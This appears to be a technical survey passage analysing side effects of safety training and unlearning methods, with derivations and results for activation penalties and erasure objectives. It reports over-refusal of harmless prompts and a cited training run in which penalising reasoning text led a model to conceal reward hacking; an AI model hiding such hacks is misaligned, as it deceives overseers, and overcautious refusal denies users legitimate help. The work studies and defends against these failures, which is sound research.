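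Each of these side effects requires a different reference loss to measure gradient conflict. Comparing the refusal gradient with the gradient on pretraining text may reveal a threat to general knowledge, but such text rarely contains harmless questions that look dangerous. To detect over-refusal, a developer would have to compare the refusal gradient with the gradient on helpful answers to those questions.

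## Penalties on internal representations

The side effects of refusal training depend heavily on how the refusals are worded. A penalty on activations avoids this problem because it doesn't train the model on refusal text, and it can target a single direction among the thousands in each layer. But training changes activations by changing parameters, which are shared across all inputs, so the penalty can still affect the model's predictions on unrelated text.

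### From activations to parameters

For one layer and one input, the safety-direction penalty introduced earlier is $\gamma d^2$, where $d = (h(\theta) - h^{\mathrm{base}})\cdot \hat S$ is the displacement of the activation $h$. The *Jacobian* $J$ is a matrix with one row for each entry of $h$ and one column for each parameter. It gives the rate at which each parameter changes each entry. Since $h^{\mathrm{base}}$ comes from a frozen copy of the model, only $h$ varies during training, and the chain rule gives

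$$\nabla_\theta d = J^\top \hat S, \qquad \nabla_\theta(\gamma d^2) = 2\gamma d\, J^\top \hat S.$$

This gradient is zero at the start of training, when the model and its frozen copy are identical, and the factor $d$ makes it stronger as the activation drifts. Its inner product with the language modelling gradient is

$$\langle g_{\mathrm{LM}},\, 2\gamma d\, J^\top \hat S\rangle = 2\gamma d\, \hat S^\top J g_{\mathrm{LM}}.$$

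A small descent step on the language modelling loss moves the activation by $-\eta J g_{\mathrm{LM}}$, which changes $d^2$ by $-2\eta d\, \hat S^\top J g_{\mathrm{LM}}$. The two gradients therefore conflict exactly when learning from the text increases the displacement. There would be no measurable conflict at the first step, and conflict later in training may only mean that the penalty is resisting drift, as intended.

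The penalty's own step also moves activations in other directions. If $J'$ is the Jacobian for a different input, the step changes that input's activation by

$$J'\Delta\theta = -2\eta\gamma d\, J' J^\top \hat S,$$

which is usually not parallel to $\hat S$. Take a small linear network that computes $h = AWx$, with

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat S = (1, 0),$$

and suppose that training changes only $W$. A penalty step on input $x$ then changes the activation for another input $x'$ by

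$$-2\eta\gamma d\,(x\cdot x')\,AA^\top \hat S = -2\eta\gamma d\,(x\cdot x')\,(2, 1).$$

The penalty measures only the first coordinate, but its step moves the second coordinate half as far as the first. If the second coordinate encodes useful information, such as the subject of a question, the step can damage it. The size of the change depends on how much $x'$ overlaps with $x$, whether or not $x'$ is related to safety. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call their geometry a local account because updates to shared parameters can link directions and layers.

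### Choosing the direction and the layers

Zhu and colleagues call their method the Safety-Direction Penalty. They took the safety direction from activations at the last token of each refusal or compliant reply. Every refusal had the same wording, so the direction may partly represent that wording and may miss other ways of refusing.

They also extracted a *reasoning direction* $\hat R$ from four sets of mathematics and science problems. It runs from the mean activation on the model's own wrong answers to the mean activation on correct reference solutions. The model did not write the reference solutions, so $\hat R$ may also separate the model's style from theirs.

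To compare the two directions, they used a whitened cosine:

$$\cos_w(\hat R, \hat S) = \frac{\hat R^\top \Sigma^{-1}\hat S}{\sqrt{(\hat R^\top\Sigma^{-1}\hat R)\,(\hat S^\top\Sigma^{-1}\hat S)}}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations over 600 prompts, with a small constant added to its diagonal. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, which can make unrelated directions look similar, and $\Sigma^{-1}$ corrects for this. The whitened cosine was negative from layer 10 onward in the 3B model and from layer 4 onward in the 7B model (layers are numbered from zero). In the layers first chosen for the penalty, its mean size was about 0.13 in both models.

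Zhu and colleagues conclude that better reasoning slightly but systematically reduces safety. The whitened cosine is weak evidence of gradient conflict, although some theories of an intrinsic trade-off start from such angles. By the chain rule, the gradients of the projections on $\hat R$ and $\hat S$ are $J^\top \hat R$ and $J^\top \hat S$, and their inner product is $\hat R^\top JJ^\top \hat S$. The whitened cosine uses $\Sigma^{-1}$ instead of $JJ^\top$, so its sign can differ. The estimate of $\Sigma$ is also poor. The 7B model's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so 600 prompts show no variation in about 3,000 of them, and the formula gives those dimensions the most weight.

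To choose the layers, they compared how much reasoning training had changed each layer's activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. They measured change as one minus *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), a similarity score that equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same pattern of similarities between prompts. The ratio of change on harmful prompts to change on harmless prompts peaked at 2.27 in layers 20 to 26 of the 3B model, and at 1.50 in layers 15 to 19 of the 7B model.

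Results from simple classifiers also supported this choice. After reasoning training, a classifier that read the activations still separated harmful from harmless prompts with 98 per cent accuracy. A second classifier, which predicted whether the model would refuse, did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. The activations still contained the information that a request was harmful, but it no longer reliably led to a refusal.

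### Results on two Qwen models

At each training step, the program runs a reasoning example through the model with and without the low-rank correction, and penalises the displacement along $\hat S$ that the correction causes. This stage uses no harmful prompts, but Zhu and colleagues measured the displacement on them. In the penalised layers of the 7B model, the mean was −7.08 after ordinary reasoning training and +0.05 with the penalty. These measurements are better evidence that the penalty protects behaviour on harmful prompts than their argument that the correction $\Delta W$ is the same for every input. The correction's effect, $\Delta W x$, depends on the input, so the displacement can be zero on reasoning text and large elsewhere.

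The table gives their results as percentages. The harmful share is the proportion of 300 harmful requests that the model fulfilled, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge.

| Model and test | Original | Reasoning training | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, harmful share | 10.0 | 20.3 | 10.0 |
| 3B, SafetyBench | 69.1 | 57.9 | 69.6 |
| 3B, GPQA | 29.7 | 28.6 | 25.9 |
| 3B, AIME 2024 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
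| 3B, AIME 2025 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 7B, harmful share | 13.3 | 25.3 | 11.3 |
| 7B, SafetyBench | 79.5 | 76.5 | 79.4 |
| 7B, GPQA | 33.3 | 35.7 | 31.3 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 10.4 | 10.8 | 15.0 |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 10.4 | 7.5 | 9.6 |

The penalty restored both safety scores to about their original levels. Zhu and colleagues compare reasoning scores mainly with those of the original model, but a developer who wants to teach reasoning would also compare them with those from the unpenalised run. Reasoning training raised the 7B model's GPQA score by 2.4 points, but the penalised model scored 4.4 points lower than the unpenalised one. The 3B model scored lower with the penalty than without it on all three reasoning tests, while the 7B model scored higher with it on both years of AIME.

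These differences are uncertain. Each GPQA score comes from one run over 448 questions and has a standard error of about two points, and each AIME test has only 30 problems. Training also seems to vary considerably between runs. When Zhu and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5 on the 3B model, the harmful share was 7.7, 10.3, 18.0, 10.0, 9.3 and 13.3 per cent. Repeated judging of the same answers changed the share by at most 1.3 points, so variation in judging cannot explain the uneven pattern. All six values are below 20.3, which supports a real benefit but not a precise estimate of its size. The researchers also used the same 300 harmful prompts to choose the layers and test safety, which may make the results look better than they would on new prompts.

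Zhu and colleagues found the problem that the penalty addresses, lower safety without worse reasoning, in only two of seven training runs. The other five went differently:

- The 3B Qwen model became slightly more harmful after training on MetaMathQA, a set of worked mathematics solutions, but its reasoning scores fell.
- Gemma 3 4B gave mixed safety results, with its harmful share falling from 12.7 to 5.0 per cent and its SafetyBench score from 71.1 to 63.1, and it became worse at AIME.
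- Ministral 3 3B fulfilled slightly fewer harmful requests, but its SafetyBench score fell from 68.5 to 35.8 and its GPQA score from 41.5 to 19.0.
- The 14B Qwen model fulfilled slightly fewer harmful requests in both of its runs and improved on GPQA.

They did not apply the penalty in these settings, so its cost for a model that does not need it is unknown.

The 14B model's results also suggest an explanation that does not depend on the angle between two directions. After reasoning training, the 3B and 7B models wrote out a train of thought for 46 and 60 per cent of the harmful prompts. About 40 per cent of those responses were harmful, compared with 2 to 4 per cent of responses without one. The 14B model did so for only one of the 300 prompts. Safety may therefore have suffered mainly where a model used its new style of answering on harmful requests.

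### Displacement in unpenalised layers

The first attempt on the 3B model failed. With a penalty on layers 20 to 26, the mean absolute displacement in those layers fell from about 0.47 to about 0.09, but the harmful share fell only from 20.3 to 18.7 per cent. Displacement persisted in the later layers, 27 to 35. Its mean absolute value there fell from 5.7 to 4.0, but its signed mean was −3.0, compared with −2.8 without any penalty. Zhu and colleagues call this *displacement compensation*.

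The penalty on the activation at layer 26 gives no gradient to the weights of layer 27 or any later layer. The activation does not depend on those weights, so their columns in the Jacobian $J$ are zero. The language modelling loss can still change those weights freely.

A two-number example shows how a penalty can then reach zero without protecting refusal. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the displacements in an early and a late layer, and suppose that the tendency to refuse changes by $u_1 + u_2$. Let the training data push that sum towards −2, with a penalty on the early layer only:

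$$L = \tfrac12(u_1 + u_2 + 2)^2 + \gamma u_1^2.$$

Without the penalty, gradient descent from zero ends at $(-1, -1)$. With it, the minimum is at $(0, -2)$, where both terms are zero. The penalty eliminates the displacement in the early layer and doubles it in the late layer, but the tendency to refuse falls by 2 in both cases.

When Zhu and colleagues penalised only layers 20 and 21, the average size of the displacement in the next five layers grew to 2.8 times its unpenalised value, and the SafetyBench score fell to 46.0. Extending the penalty to layers 19 to 32, where the CKA ratio was above 1, worked. The mean displacement from layer 27 onward was then only +0.16, but this average includes +4.7 in layer 33 and −3.5 in layer 35, two layers the penalty did not cover.

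For the 7B model, penalising layers 15 to 19 was enough, and displacement also nearly disappeared in the next five layers. Extending the penalty to layer 23 raised the harmful share from 11.3 to 19.3 per cent. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to compensation in layer 24, where displacement grew from −2.7 to −5.9. Yet displacement in that layer was −19.3 with no penalty, and the wider penalty more than halved displacement in the last three layers. Smaller displacement therefore did not reliably mean a safer model.

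### Representation Bending

A different kind of loss deliberately moves activations away from their original positions when the text is harmful, much as activation-based erasure does. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, train a low-rank correction with four terms:

$$L = \tfrac12\|v_s\| - a\,\|v_u\| - b\,\cos(A_u) + c\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

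The vector $v_s$ is the change in activations on safe text, which includes harmless conversations and refusals of harmful prompts. The first term keeps this change small. The vector $v_u$ is the change in activations on harmful prompts with harmful answers, and the second term rewards making it large. The third term rewards similarity among the activations $A_u$ on harmful prompts, whichever kind of answer follows. The fourth term is a KL penalty on safe text to preserve the model's ordinary output distribution.

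The gradient of the second term with respect to the activation is $-a\,v_u/\|v_u\|$. Unlike the gradient of $\gamma d^2$, it has the same length, $a$, however far the activation has already moved. The second term has no minimum, so only the other terms and the length of training limit how far the activation moves. It also doesn't specify where the activation should end up. The third term helps with this because $A_u$ includes activations on refusals, which the first term holds near their original positions. Making the harmful activations similar to one another should therefore draw them towards refusal.

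Yousefpour and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B against eight kinds of attack. The average attack success rate fell from 60.6 to 3.2 per cent for Mistral and from 34.0 to 3.1 per cent for Llama. Average capability on eight benchmarks fell by 1.5 points for Mistral and 1.2 points for Llama, so a large change inside the network need not reduce capability much.

The method's drawbacks were more visible in over-refusal, especially for a smaller model. Gemma 2 2B kept its MMLU score but refused more harmless prompts that look dangerous. The share it answered fell from 98.8 to 82.8 per cent on one test and from 78.7 to 70.3 per cent on XSTest. Yousefpour and colleagues also found that the method was sometimes sensitive to the loss weights, and that fine-tuning on unsafe data brought the harmful behaviour back.

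### RefusalGuard's subspace penalty

*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) addresses the return of harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. Like the Safety-Direction Penalty, the method protects an already safe model while the model learns something else, but it covers several refusal directions at once. If the columns of $B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace as those directions, $P = BB^\top$ projects any vector onto that subspace.

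The method freezes all the model's weights and trains small modules that edit the activations of selected layers as text passes through. If a module changes $h$ into $\tilde h$, the loss is

$$L = L_{\mathrm{task}} + \lambda\,\|P(\tilde h - h)\|^2,$$

averaged over the edited positions and summed over the layers. The penalty's gradient with respect to the edit is $2\lambda P(\tilde h - h)$, which is zero for any edit at right angles to the subspace. Such an edit can still affect refusal, because the frozen later layers process it and may turn it into a movement along their own refusal directions. The penalty also compares the activation just before and just after each edit, not with the original model's activation. It therefore does not count movement that an earlier edit has already caused.

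Asif and Amiri fine-tuned several safe models on only ten harmful examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, the table gives the percentage of successful attacks on AdvBench (a set of harmful requests) and accuracy on GSM8K (a test of school mathematics). Circuit Breaker is an earlier method that redirects activations on harmful text.

| Method | Successful attacks | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 70.5 | 76.0 |
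| Circuit Breaker | 23.0 | 73.0 |
| Representation Bending | 12.0 | 70.5 |
| RefusalGuard | 0.9 | 67.0 |

For every model tested, RefusalGuard was the safest method and had the lowest accuracy on all three capability tests. The comparison does not include the original Llama model's accuracy, so it does not show the alignment tax relative to that model.

RefusalGuard reduced accuracy less when the training data was harmless. After fine-tuning on GSM8K with LoRA, Llama 3.1 8B reached 81.0 per cent accuracy, and 36.0 per cent of AdvBench attacks succeeded. With RefusalGuard, it reached 79.3 per cent accuracy, and 3.5 per cent of attacks succeeded. Results were similar for fine-tuning on medical questions and on general instructions, where RefusalGuard lowered accuracy by about two points.

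LoRA and RefusalGuard differ in how they change the model as well as in the penalty, so a cleaner comparison varies only $\lambda$. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 reduced the rate of successful attacks from 41 to 12 per cent and lowered the general ability score from 78.1 to 77.2. Raising it further to 0.5 reduced the attack rate to 7 per cent, the same as the original model's, but lowered the ability score to 74.9. The second increase therefore reduced the attack rate by only 5 points, compared with 29 for the first, but lowered ability by 2.3 points rather than 0.9. Asif and Amiri conclude that much of the lost safety came from avoidable damage to the refusal directions. Their results do not settle whether the remaining trade-off between safety and ability is intrinsic, since they come from a single method with one fixed subspace.

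### Low penalties without the intended behaviour

Training may reduce the penalised quantity in a way that the developer did not want. After successful training with the wider penalty, Zhu and colleagues' 3B model fulfilled 30 of the 300 harmful requests. But 181 of the 270 responses counted as refusals were repetitive loops of reasoning, and 56 of those loops contained some harmful content before the model ran out of space. The judge assessed only the text after the train of thought, so it did not count the harmful content in the loops.

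The 7B model instead met the safety target mostly by reasoning about fewer harmful prompts. It wrote out a train of thought for 18 per cent of them, down from 60 per cent without the penalty. When it did write one, the response was harmful about as often as before (42 per cent of the time, compared with 39). If the model also reasoned less on science questions, this could explain part of its lower GPQA score.

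Representation Bending can leave a model incoherent. When Yousefpour and colleagues forced their Llama model to begin with a compliant opening, it continued with random tokens. This blocks the harmful answer, but they warn that the method may also cause gibberish in other cases. Penalties on written reasoning can fail in a similar way. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run in which such pressure made words about reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) 61 per cent rarer, while the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

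Penalising a quantity can also make it less useful as a warning sign. After ordinary reasoning training, displacement had a rank correlation with the change in harmfulness of 0.48 in the 3B model and 0.28 in the 7B model, among the prompts whose harmfulness score changed. (The positive correlation is puzzling, because Zhu and colleagues count movement towards refusal as positive displacement.) With the penalty, the correlations were −0.16 and −0.12, neither statistically significant. Zhu and colleagues take this to suggest that the penalty worked, but the two models still fulfilled 30 and 34 of the 300 harmful requests, and displacement no longer helped to identify them.

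## Erasure objectives and the knowledge to be kept

Refusal training and activation penalties change how a model responds to dangerous requests, but the knowledge behind a dangerous answer may stay in the network, where an attack could still extract it. Erasure, which most researchers call *unlearning*, aims to remove that knowledge. How much capability the model loses depends on how the objective behaves as the model forgets, and on how much of the unwanted knowledge the model also uses for other purposes.

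### Why gradient ascent overwhelms the retain loss

Training with a subtracted forget loss, usually called *gradient ascent*, lowers $\log p$ for each forget token. The gradient on the token's logit has size $1-p$, as in refusal training. That gradient shrinks toward zero as refusal training raises $p$, but gradient ascent lowers $p$, so the gradient grows from 0.1 at $p = 0.9$ to 0.99 at $p = 0.01$. A retain token predicted with probability 0.9 still contributes only 0.1, so if the two terms begin with equal gradients per token, the forget term ends up about ten times as strong.

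A fixed loss weight is a poor remedy because the gradient ascent objective has no lower bound. Reducing a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the objective by 4.6, as much as reducing it from 1 to 0.01, even though the model already rarely produces the token at 0.01. With equal weights, the total loss still falls if this reduction raises the retain loss by 4.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Unlearning*, describe the problem as gradient explosion, because the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to $p$ is $1/p$. However, the gradient with respect to the logit never exceeds 1. The more basic problem is that this gradient never fades, so the parameters keep changing long after the model has forgotten the text.

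*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test of erasure, with multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, where guessing scores 25 per cent. In *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent to erase the biology knowledge from Zephyr 7B, a small chat model. Its accuracy on the biology questions fell from 64.4 to 24.7 per cent, but its MMLU score also fell, from 59.8 to 24.7. Adding a language modelling loss on Wikipedia text raised MMLU only to 25.1. When the target was cybersecurity, the same combination lowered MMLU only to 55.6.

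### Damping the forget gradient

Several later objectives weaken the forget gradient as forgetting proceeds. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) starts from the DPO loss and drops the preferred answer, so each forget text becomes a rejected answer with nothing to replace it. Let $r$ be the probability that the current model gives the whole text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss, known as NPO, and its gradient are

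$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad \nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight. At the start, $r = 1$ and the weight is 1. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $r = 10^{-10}$, $r^\beta$ is 0.1 and the weight is about 0.18. Unlike the gradient ascent loss, this loss cannot fall below zero.

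A ratio of $10^{-10}$ is less extreme than it looks, because $r$ is the product of the changes in every token's probability. A text of 100 tokens reaches this ratio when the typical token has lost a fifth of its probability, but a text of ten tokens reaches it only when the typical token has lost nine tenths. NPO therefore damps the gradient from long texts sooner. A variant called SimNPO divides the log-probability by the length of the text and does not use the original model.

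For a single text, NPO multiplies the gradient-ascent gradient by a positive weight, so its direction and its cosine with the retain gradient stay the same. NPO therefore corrects the imbalance in size but not the conflict. In *GRU*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked the cosine between the forget and retain gradients while training a Llama 2 model to forget invented authors. The cosine stayed negative throughout with both gradient ascent and NPO.

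Damping can also work token by token. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares such schemes, including one that multiplies each token's gradient by a power of its current probability. Pan and colleagues instead replace $\log p$ with $-\log(1-p)$, adding a small constant that keeps the loss finite at $p = 1$. The table gives the size of the gradient on the target token's logit, with the power in the weighting scheme set to 1.

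| Token's probability | Gradient ascent: $1-p$ | Weighted by probability: $p(1-p)$ | Bounded loss: $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Both alternatives stop acting on a token once the model has forgotten it. The bounded loss also acts most strongly on the tokens that the model still retains best.

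Yang and colleagues tested weighting on TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. They trained Llama 2 7B to forget a tenth of the authors, with a retain loss on the others, and scored how readily the model could still reproduce the answers. Before erasure, the score was about 0.86 for the authors to be forgotten and 0.85 for the rest. Gradient ascent reduced the two scores to 0.00 and 0.21, and NPO reduced them to 0.10 and 0.64. Weighting tokens by probability gave 0.003 and 0.65, so it erased nearly as much as gradient ascent and left the score for the other authors about three times as high.

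Without a retain loss, NPO's damping is not enough to remove the target knowledge while keeping the rest. In Yang and colleagues' WMDP runs, NPO left biology accuracy at 52.6 per cent and MMLU at 56.1 per cent, so it protected general knowledge by forgetting little. Xiao and colleagues also ran NPO without a retain loss. Their model did forget, scoring 27.1 per cent on biology, but its MMLU score fell to 30.8 per cent.

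### RMU's random target

*Representation Misdirection for Unlearning* (RMU), which Li and colleagues proposed together with WMDP, acts on activations instead of token probabilities. As *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes it, training pushes activations on forget text towards a random vector and holds activations on retain text near those of a frozen copy:

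$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\|h - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\|h - h^{\mathrm{base}}\|^2.$$

Here $u$ is a random direction that stays fixed during training, $c$ sets the target's distance along it, and $\alpha$ is the retain weight. The forget term's gradient with respect to the activation is $2(h - cu)$, which shrinks to zero as the activation reaches its target, so RMU avoids the divergence seen with gradient ascent. The choice of $c$ still matters, and a variant described in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) sets it in proportion to the length of the original activation.

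Like the safety-direction penalty, the retain term has no gradient at the first step, so a cosine measured then cannot show whether the forget term is about to damage language modelling. The random target also does not depend on content. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises this kind of unselective disturbance because harmful and harmless knowledge can overlap in activation space.

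According to *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), RMU can lower biology accuracy on WMDP without greatly lowering MMLU. Published results vary a good deal, though. Xiao and colleagues report 28.0 per cent on the biology questions and 50.1 on MMLU. Wang and colleagues report 26 and 41, after reducing $\alpha$ from its default of 1,200 to 100 because they found the official code unstable. The settings probably explain most of the nine-point difference in MMLU, since the two models had similar biology accuracy after unlearning.

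### Three methods that change the direction of the step

Damping leaves the direction of each text's gradient as it was. Three other methods alter the direction, and they differ in what they protect.

GRU (gradient rectified unlearning) protects the retain gradient as a whole. It applies PCGrad's projection only to the forget gradient and averages the noisy retain gradient over recent batches to smooth it.

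Xiao and colleagues' method, SAGO, protects the retain gradient separately for each parameter. The update takes the forget gradient's entry where the retain and forget gradients have the same sign, and the retain gradient's entry otherwise. This ensures that no entry of the update opposes the retain gradient, but SAGO gives no such guarantee for forgetting. For example, with a retain gradient of $(1, 2)$ and a forget gradient of $(1, -3)$, the update is $(1, 2)$. Its inner product with the forget gradient is −5, so this step reinforces the knowledge that should be erased.

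MOLLM, from Pan and colleagues, combines the gradients of the bounded forget loss, the retain loss and a KL penalty on the retain set. It removes from each gradient the component that lies in the plane of the other two, then averages the three results. Each result lowers its own loss and leaves the others unchanged to first order, so the average lowers all three.

The table compares GRU and SAGO with a plain weighted sum of the same forget and retain losses. Each cell gives the score on the material to be forgotten (lower is better), then the score on the material to be kept. For WMDP, these are accuracy on the biology questions and on MMLU. MUSE tests erasure of copyrighted text, and RWKU tests erasure of facts about famous people.

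| Method, benchmark and forget loss | Original model | Weighted sum | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, WMDP, gradient ascent | 63.7 / 58.1 | 24.7 / 25.9 | 24.7 / 30.0 |
| GRU, WMDP, NPO | 63.7 / 58.1 | 27.1 / 47.2 | 26.4 / 50.3 |
| GRU, MUSE, NPO | 45.9 / 69.4 | 0.0 / 23.6 | 0.0 / 30.7 |
| SAGO, WMDP, gradient ascent | 64.4 / 59.8 | 24.7 / 25.1 | 26.0 / 54.1 |
| SAGO, WMDP, NPO | 64.4 / 59.8 | 30.5 / 38.2 | 30.0 / 56.0 |
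| SAGO, WMDP, SimNPO | 64.4 / 59.8 | 26.1 / 26.7 | 28.2 / 57.4 |
| SAGO, RWKU, SimNPO | 83.2 / 85.1 | 9.0 / 44.9 | 12.9 / 56.9 |

Both methods retained more knowledge in every row, and SAGO's gains on WMDP were far larger. Some of that difference comes from the baselines. With NPO and a retain loss on the same Zephyr model, Wang and colleagues' weighted sum forgot more than Xiao and colleagues' did and still scored nine points higher on MMLU. Xiao and colleagues varied both loss weights between 0.1 and 1.0 where necessary to match the amount of forgetting across methods, not to find the weighted sum with the best retention. Against Wang and colleagues' weighted sum, SAGO's advantage on MMLU with NPO falls from 18 points to nine, and SAGO forgets three points less.

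On TOFU, Wang and colleagues score forgetting by comparing the model's answers with those of a model never trained on the erased authors. A score of 0 means no statistically detectable difference, and more negative scores are worse. When Llama 2 7B had to forget a tenth of the authors, the weighted sum with gradient ascent scored −13.9, and general utility fell from 0.63 to 0.39. With GRU, the forgetting score was −11.8 and utility fell to 0.54. In runs that erased a twentieth of the authors, gradient ascent reduced utility to zero with or without clipping of large gradients, while utility with GRU was 0.51.

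Pan and colleagues tested MOLLM on Llama 3 8B with PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of harmful questions with harmful and harmless answers. The original model gave harmful responses 79.2 per cent of the time. The weighted sum reduced this to 5.5 per cent and MOLLM to 3.5 per cent. The original model scored 1.75 on a measure of fluency based on the loss on retain data, where lower is better, while the weighted sum scored 1.88 and MOLLM 1.69.

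The absence of conflict does not explain this result by itself. When Pan and colleagues kept MOLLM's method for choosing a direction but restored the unbounded forget loss, no step conflicted with any of the three gradients, yet fluency worsened to 4.27. A smaller learning rate improved it to 1.92, still slightly worse than the weighted sum. The bounded loss was therefore essential to MOLLM's advantage, and the weighted sum in the comparison did not use a bounded loss. Only 0.2 per cent of the weighted sum's steps pointed against the retain gradient, yet its fluency was still worse than the original model's.

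Xiao and colleagues' measurements on the cybersecurity task support the same conclusion. In the weighted-sum run, the forget and retain gradients had a mean cosine of −0.40, but the combined update had a mean cosine of +0.50 with the forget gradient and +0.42 with the retain gradient. On average, then, the combined update was in a direction that lowered both losses. Part of the +0.42 is automatic, because the update includes the retain gradient. The retain loss was also computed on Wikipedia text, so a step that lowered it could still have harmed the knowledge that MMLU tests.

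### Conflict in separate directions of one gradient

A single cosine for the whole network can hide strong conflict in some directions and agreement in others. Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, examine this by splitting the gradient of each layer. A layer's weights form a matrix, so the gradient is a matrix too, and a singular value decomposition writes the combined gradient as a sum of separate directions:

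$$G_f + G_r = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

$G_f$ is the forget gradient, $G_r$ is the retain gradient, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the combined update in direction $v_i$. The two gradients contribute $G_f v_i$ and $G_r v_i$ to the update in that direction, and the cosine between these vectors measures how closely the gradients agree there.

Because the two contributions add up to a vector of length $\sigma_i$, a small $\sigma_i$ can mean that two large contributions have cancelled. Bai and colleagues prove that if $\sigma_i$ is at most a fraction $\rho$ of the summed lengths of the contributions, with $\rho$ below about 0.71, the cosine between them is at most $2\rho^2 - 1$, which is −0.98 for $\rho = 0.1$. They also prove that when the cosine is negative enough, a small step in that direction improves one loss only by worsening the other.

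The converse, that conflict makes a direction weak, does not hold without further assumptions. Suppose the forget contribution is $(3, 0)$ and the retain contribution is $(-2.9, 0)$. Their sum has length 0.1, so the direction looks weak. If the retain contribution is only $(-0.3, 0)$, the two still point in opposite directions, but their sum has length 2.7. Gradient ascent produces this second case, in which a large forget gradient overrides a small retain gradient, so the most damaging conflicts may lie in strong directions. To link weak directions to conflict more generally, Bai and colleagues assume that neither gradient's size varies much from one direction to another.

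The method drops the weakest directions from each update. On TOFU with Llama 2 7B, it raised the average of the utility and forgetting scores in five of six comparisons, by 0.0125 overall. When the model had to forget a tenth of the authors in the dataset, utility rose from 0.731 to 0.748 with the better of two base methods, but with a twentieth of the authors it fell from 0.752 to 0.728. Small gains would be expected under plain gradient descent, because a weak direction already contributes little to the step. The singular values are also only a proxy for agreement between the two gradients, since measuring it directly would require computing each gradient separately.

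### Erasing a fictional author

In TOFU, the knowledge to be erased has almost no overlap with the knowledge to be kept. The authors it describes are fictional, so nothing else the model knows depends on where they were born or what they wrote. The benchmark also provides a rarely available comparison model, which has the same architecture but was trained only on the authors to be kept. With a tenth of the authors left out of training, this retrained Llama 2 model had a utility score of 0.614, compared with 0.633 for the model trained on all of them. For the smaller Phi-1.5, the retrained model scored slightly higher than the original.

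The retrained model lacks these facts and keeps nearly all its utility, so the network can do both. The weighted sum with gradient ascent reduced Llama 2's utility by 0.24, and at least 0.22 of that loss was avoidable. Yet the cosine between the forget and retain gradients stayed negative throughout Wang and colleagues' runs on the same benchmark. Gradients in a real language model can therefore conflict persistently even when erasure requires almost no loss of utility, as in the two-parameter example.

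The conflict probably comes more from common wording than from the facts to be erased. One answer in TOFU names the universities where an invented author, Hina Ameen, studied geology. Gradient ascent makes the names less probable, but also phrases such as "at the University of", which the model needs for every other author. Yang and colleagues marked by hand the tokens that carry each answer's meaning and gave them more weight than the rest. Retention improved over plain gradient ascent, which fits this explanation.

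Better methods match the retrained model in retention but not in forgetting. SimNPO with a retain loss and GRU reached a utility of 0.617, level with the retrained model. Its forgetting score was −9.4, so its answers were still easy to tell from those of a model that had never been trained on data about the authors.

### Erasing hazardous biology

Someone who understands how viruses enter cells, how laboratories grow them and why some mutations spread already knows part of what a dangerous protocol requires. The forget set therefore involves some of the same knowledge as the general biology that a developer wants to keep. To stop giving a hazardous answer that follows from two textbook facts, a model must lose one of the facts, lose the ability to combine them, or learn to withhold the conclusion, which is closer to refusal than to erasure.

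In SAGO's best WMDP result, biology accuracy fell to 28.2 per cent and MMLU was only 2.4 points below the original model's score. MMLU covers dozens of subjects, from law to mathematics, so a small overall drop can include a large loss in general biology. If general biology made up 5 per cent of the questions, a model could lose 40 points on them and its overall score would fall by only two. Xiao and colleagues used ordinary Wikipedia text as the retain set and did not report general biology separately, so their result does not show whether the model kept that knowledge.

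The usual goal, accuracy no better than guessing, may also be too strict. A model that had never read the hazardous documents but knew textbook biology would probably beat chance on some of the questions. MUSE illustrates this with a model retrained without the text to be erased, which scored 30.1 on questions about that text, compared with 45.9 for the original model. Some of the 30.1 may come from lucky wording, but some presumably comes from related knowledge. Every method that Wang and colleagues ran on MUSE reduced this score to zero, well below the retrained model's score, and the best of them kept less than half of the original score on other material. Part of that damage may come from erasing more than the forget set had taught.

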